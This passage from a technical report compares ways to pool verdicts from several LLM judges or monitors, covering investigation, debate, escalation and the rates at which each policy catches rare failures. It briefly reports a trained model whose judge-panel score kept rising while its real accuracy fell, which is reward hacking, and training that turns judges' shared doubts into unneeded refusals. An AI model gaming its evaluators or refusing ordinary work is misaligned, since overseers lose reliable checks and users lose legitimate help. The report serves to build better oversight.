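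*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows a similar failure with newer models. A language model was trained on the average verdict of four evaluators, including itself. Its accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first and then declined, while the score the panel gave it kept rising.

Training can also magnify unnecessary caution. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a doubt the judges share can become a refusal in the model they train, and using a panel does not prevent this. The worst-case rule could make the problem worse, because one judge's unfounded doubt alone would lower the score.

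One possible remedy is to measure how unusual the response is instead of how much the judges disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response is unlike the model's typical ones. This could catch a strange response that every judge overrates, but it could also reject an unusual response that deserves its high score. It would do little about errors the judges make on ordinary responses.

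### Investigating: a supervisor that searches

Alur and colleagues tested investigation in the forecasting system described earlier, which combines ten runs of a language model. A supervising model read the runs' reasoning, identified disagreements and searched for evidence to settle them, such as how often similar events had happened. It then gave a new probability and rated its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system used the new probability only if the confidence was high, and otherwise kept the mean of the ten forecasts.

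The table compares this supervisor with other ways of using the same ten forecasts.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1199 |
| A model picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the forecasts and gives its own | 0.1168 |
| Mean of the ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| A model searches for evidence on disagreements | 0.1125 |

A model that only read the forecasts did worse than their mean. Alur and colleagues looked at its reasoning and found that it tended to give outlying opinions too much weight. The supervisor that also searched was 1.3% better than the mean. Its forecast was more accurate than all ten original forecasts on 3.8% of questions, compared with 0.6% for the model that only read.

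Search may not explain the whole difference between the two supervisors' results, because they also followed different rules for replacing the mean. The searching supervisor could replace it only when highly confident, while the other replaced it every time. A model that only read the forecasts might have done much better under the same confidence condition, but Alur and colleagues did not report that combination.

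The supervisor's improvement over the mean is also small enough to be partly luck. Alur and colleagues give two scores for randomly chosen single forecasts, 0.1199 and 0.1182. These differ by 0.0017, slightly more than the supervisor's 0.0015 advantage over the mean. This comparison is rough because single forecasts vary more than averages do, but it suggests caution about the supervisor's advantage.

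### A model that reads the judges' arguments

Reading the judges' explanations without searching has worked better in a test where those explanations could expose mistakes. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave a "fuser" model the verdicts, confidence ratings and explanations of several judges. The fuser also saw the original question and both responses, so it could judge the responses itself. The test used JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response is correct and the other contains a subtle error.

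The best fuser, Qwen3-235B, was right on 86.3% of the pairs, compared with 80.0% for a majority vote. Its expected calibration error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 for the vote. But only four of the 12 models that Tian and colleagues tried as fusers were more accurate than the majority vote, and seven were less accurate.

Tian and colleagues counted how often some of the fusers rightly or wrongly overruled the majority. The last two rows of the table combine these partial counts with the accuracy figures.

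| Fuser | Majority's errors corrected (of 70) | Majority's right answers spoiled (of 280) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 112 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 71 |

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o would have done far better by always accepting the majority's verdict. Some of their errors may have been unreadable or inconsistent answers, since several models scored well below 50% on their own, which is hard to do just by choosing the wrong response. Either way, a developer needs labelled cases to tell whether a fuser's interventions help.

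Even the best fuser might do more harm than good when the majority is usually right. It corrected 49% of the majority's errors but changed 4.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If a panel were right about 9,900 of 10,000 outputs, a fuser with the same rates would correct 49 errors and create 424 new ones. A confidence requirement like the one in Alur and colleagues' system could reduce this problem.

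### Debate

In a debate, one model argues that an item is faulty, another argues that it is sound, and a judge reads both arguments before deciding. This helps ensure that a minority warning is properly considered, because one model has to make the best case for it. In related methods, the judges argue with one another or see one another's scores and revise their own.

A judge has to interpret an argument in a debate differently from a spontaneous warning. A spontaneous warning is itself evidence of a fault, because only some items get one. In a debate, one side always argues that the item has a fault, even when it is sound, so the debate is informative only to the extent that arguments about real faults are more convincing than arguments about invented ones.

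Suppose the judge finds the case for a fault convincing for 80% of failures and 20% of sound items. A convincing case then multiplies the odds of failure by four, which raises the probability of failure from 50% to 80% if half of the items are failures. But in the earlier example, an output that one of five independent judges had flagged had only a 0.4% probability of failure, and a convincing case would raise that to about 1.5%.

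Discussion also changes how a developer should pool the results. Acharya and colleagues point out that discussion makes judges dependent by design, so their guarantees for the geometric median do not apply. They leave open whether discussion is as vulnerable to a malfunctioning judge as the mean is. If several judges read the same debate, one misleading argument could persuade all of them. Keeping the judges' verdicts from before the debate would let a developer see whether the debate gave them new evidence or only made them agree.

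### Escalating when confidence is low

It takes less work to investigate only when a judge is unsure, accepting confident verdicts and sending the rest to a stronger model or a person. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2026 method that sends a reward model's uncertain cases to a stronger language-model judge.

Escalation works only if confident verdicts are usually right. Tian and colleagues' results for single judges show how much this varies. GPT-4.1 gave a confidence above 90% or below 10% on 133 of the 350 pairs and was right on 111 of them (83%). It was right on only about half of the other 217, and escalating those to a perfect checker would have corrected 107 of GPT-4.1's 129 errors. Llama 3.3 70B was that confident on 151 pairs but right on only 81 of them, so escalating the rest would have missed about a third of its 203 errors.

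A developer can use labelled cases to set the confidence threshold. If a judge is right on all 59 of 59 randomly chosen confident verdicts, the developer can be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of such verdicts are wrong. This test is useful when both answers are common, but it barely measures whether a judge catches rare failures. If 1% of outputs are failures, a judge that confidently approves every output would pass more than half the time.

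To limit missed failures, the developer has to test the threshold on failures alone. If the judge confidently approves none of 59 representative failures, its rate of confident misses is probably below 5%. Finding that many representative failures is often the hardest part.

### What the policies cost and what they miss

None of the experiments in this section measured recall of rare failures at a fixed false positive rate. The reward-model studies measured the quality of final outputs, Alur and colleagues measured Brier scores, and Tian and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration on balanced choices. A comparison for rare failures therefore has to rely on assumed error rates.

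This example again uses five independent judges, each with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, and 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures. We assume that an investigation confirms 90% of the real failures it examines and wrongly confirms 2% of the sound outputs it examines. In the last two rows, the developer acts on three or more flags without investigating.

| Policy | Failures caught | False alarms | Investigations |
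|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule minorities (act on three or more flags) | 68 | 11 | 0 |
| Obey any flag | 99 | 2,240 | 0 |
| Investigate outputs with two flags | 89 | 16 | 235 |
| Investigate outputs with one or two flags | 96 | 56 | 2,259 |

Investigating outputs with two flags is worthwhile, because it catches 21 more failures than the majority vote and takes only 235 investigations. Also investigating lone flags catches only seven more failures in 2,024 more investigations, or about one in 290, because a lone flag is usually a false alarm when the judges are interchangeable.

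Investigating a lone flag from a specialist can be a much better use of time. In the earlier example, only the specialist could recognize 20 of the 100 failures. It alone would flag about 16 of these, along with eight sound outputs. Investigating those 24 outputs would catch about 15 failures, which is fewer than two investigations per failure caught. To prioritize these flags, the developer would have to know which judge is the specialist.

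The next table summarizes the main trade-offs.

| Policy | Main cost | Failures it leaves | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule | Very little computing or labour | Those that only a minority notices | How often judges malfunction, and whether most judges can recognize the fault |
| Obey | False alarms, or good outputs that go unrewarded in training | Those that every judge misses | Each judge's false positive rate |
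| Investigate disagreements | A search, another model or a person for each case | Those that every judge misses, and those the investigator wrongly dismisses | The investigator's error rates, and which disagreements are worth checking |

A developer can combine the policies. Software can discard malformed answers, a known specialist's warning can trigger an investigation, and an output with many flags can raise an alarm immediately. For faults that would cause severe harm, it may be worth blocking an output after a single flag until an investigation ends, if a short delay to sound outputs is acceptable.

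JuryProbe's tests showed that checking only disagreements misses every failure that all the judges approve, so some investigations should cover unanimously approved outputs. Randomly sampling these outputs is an inefficient way to catch individual failures when they are rare, but it can reveal a kind of failure that the whole panel overlooks.
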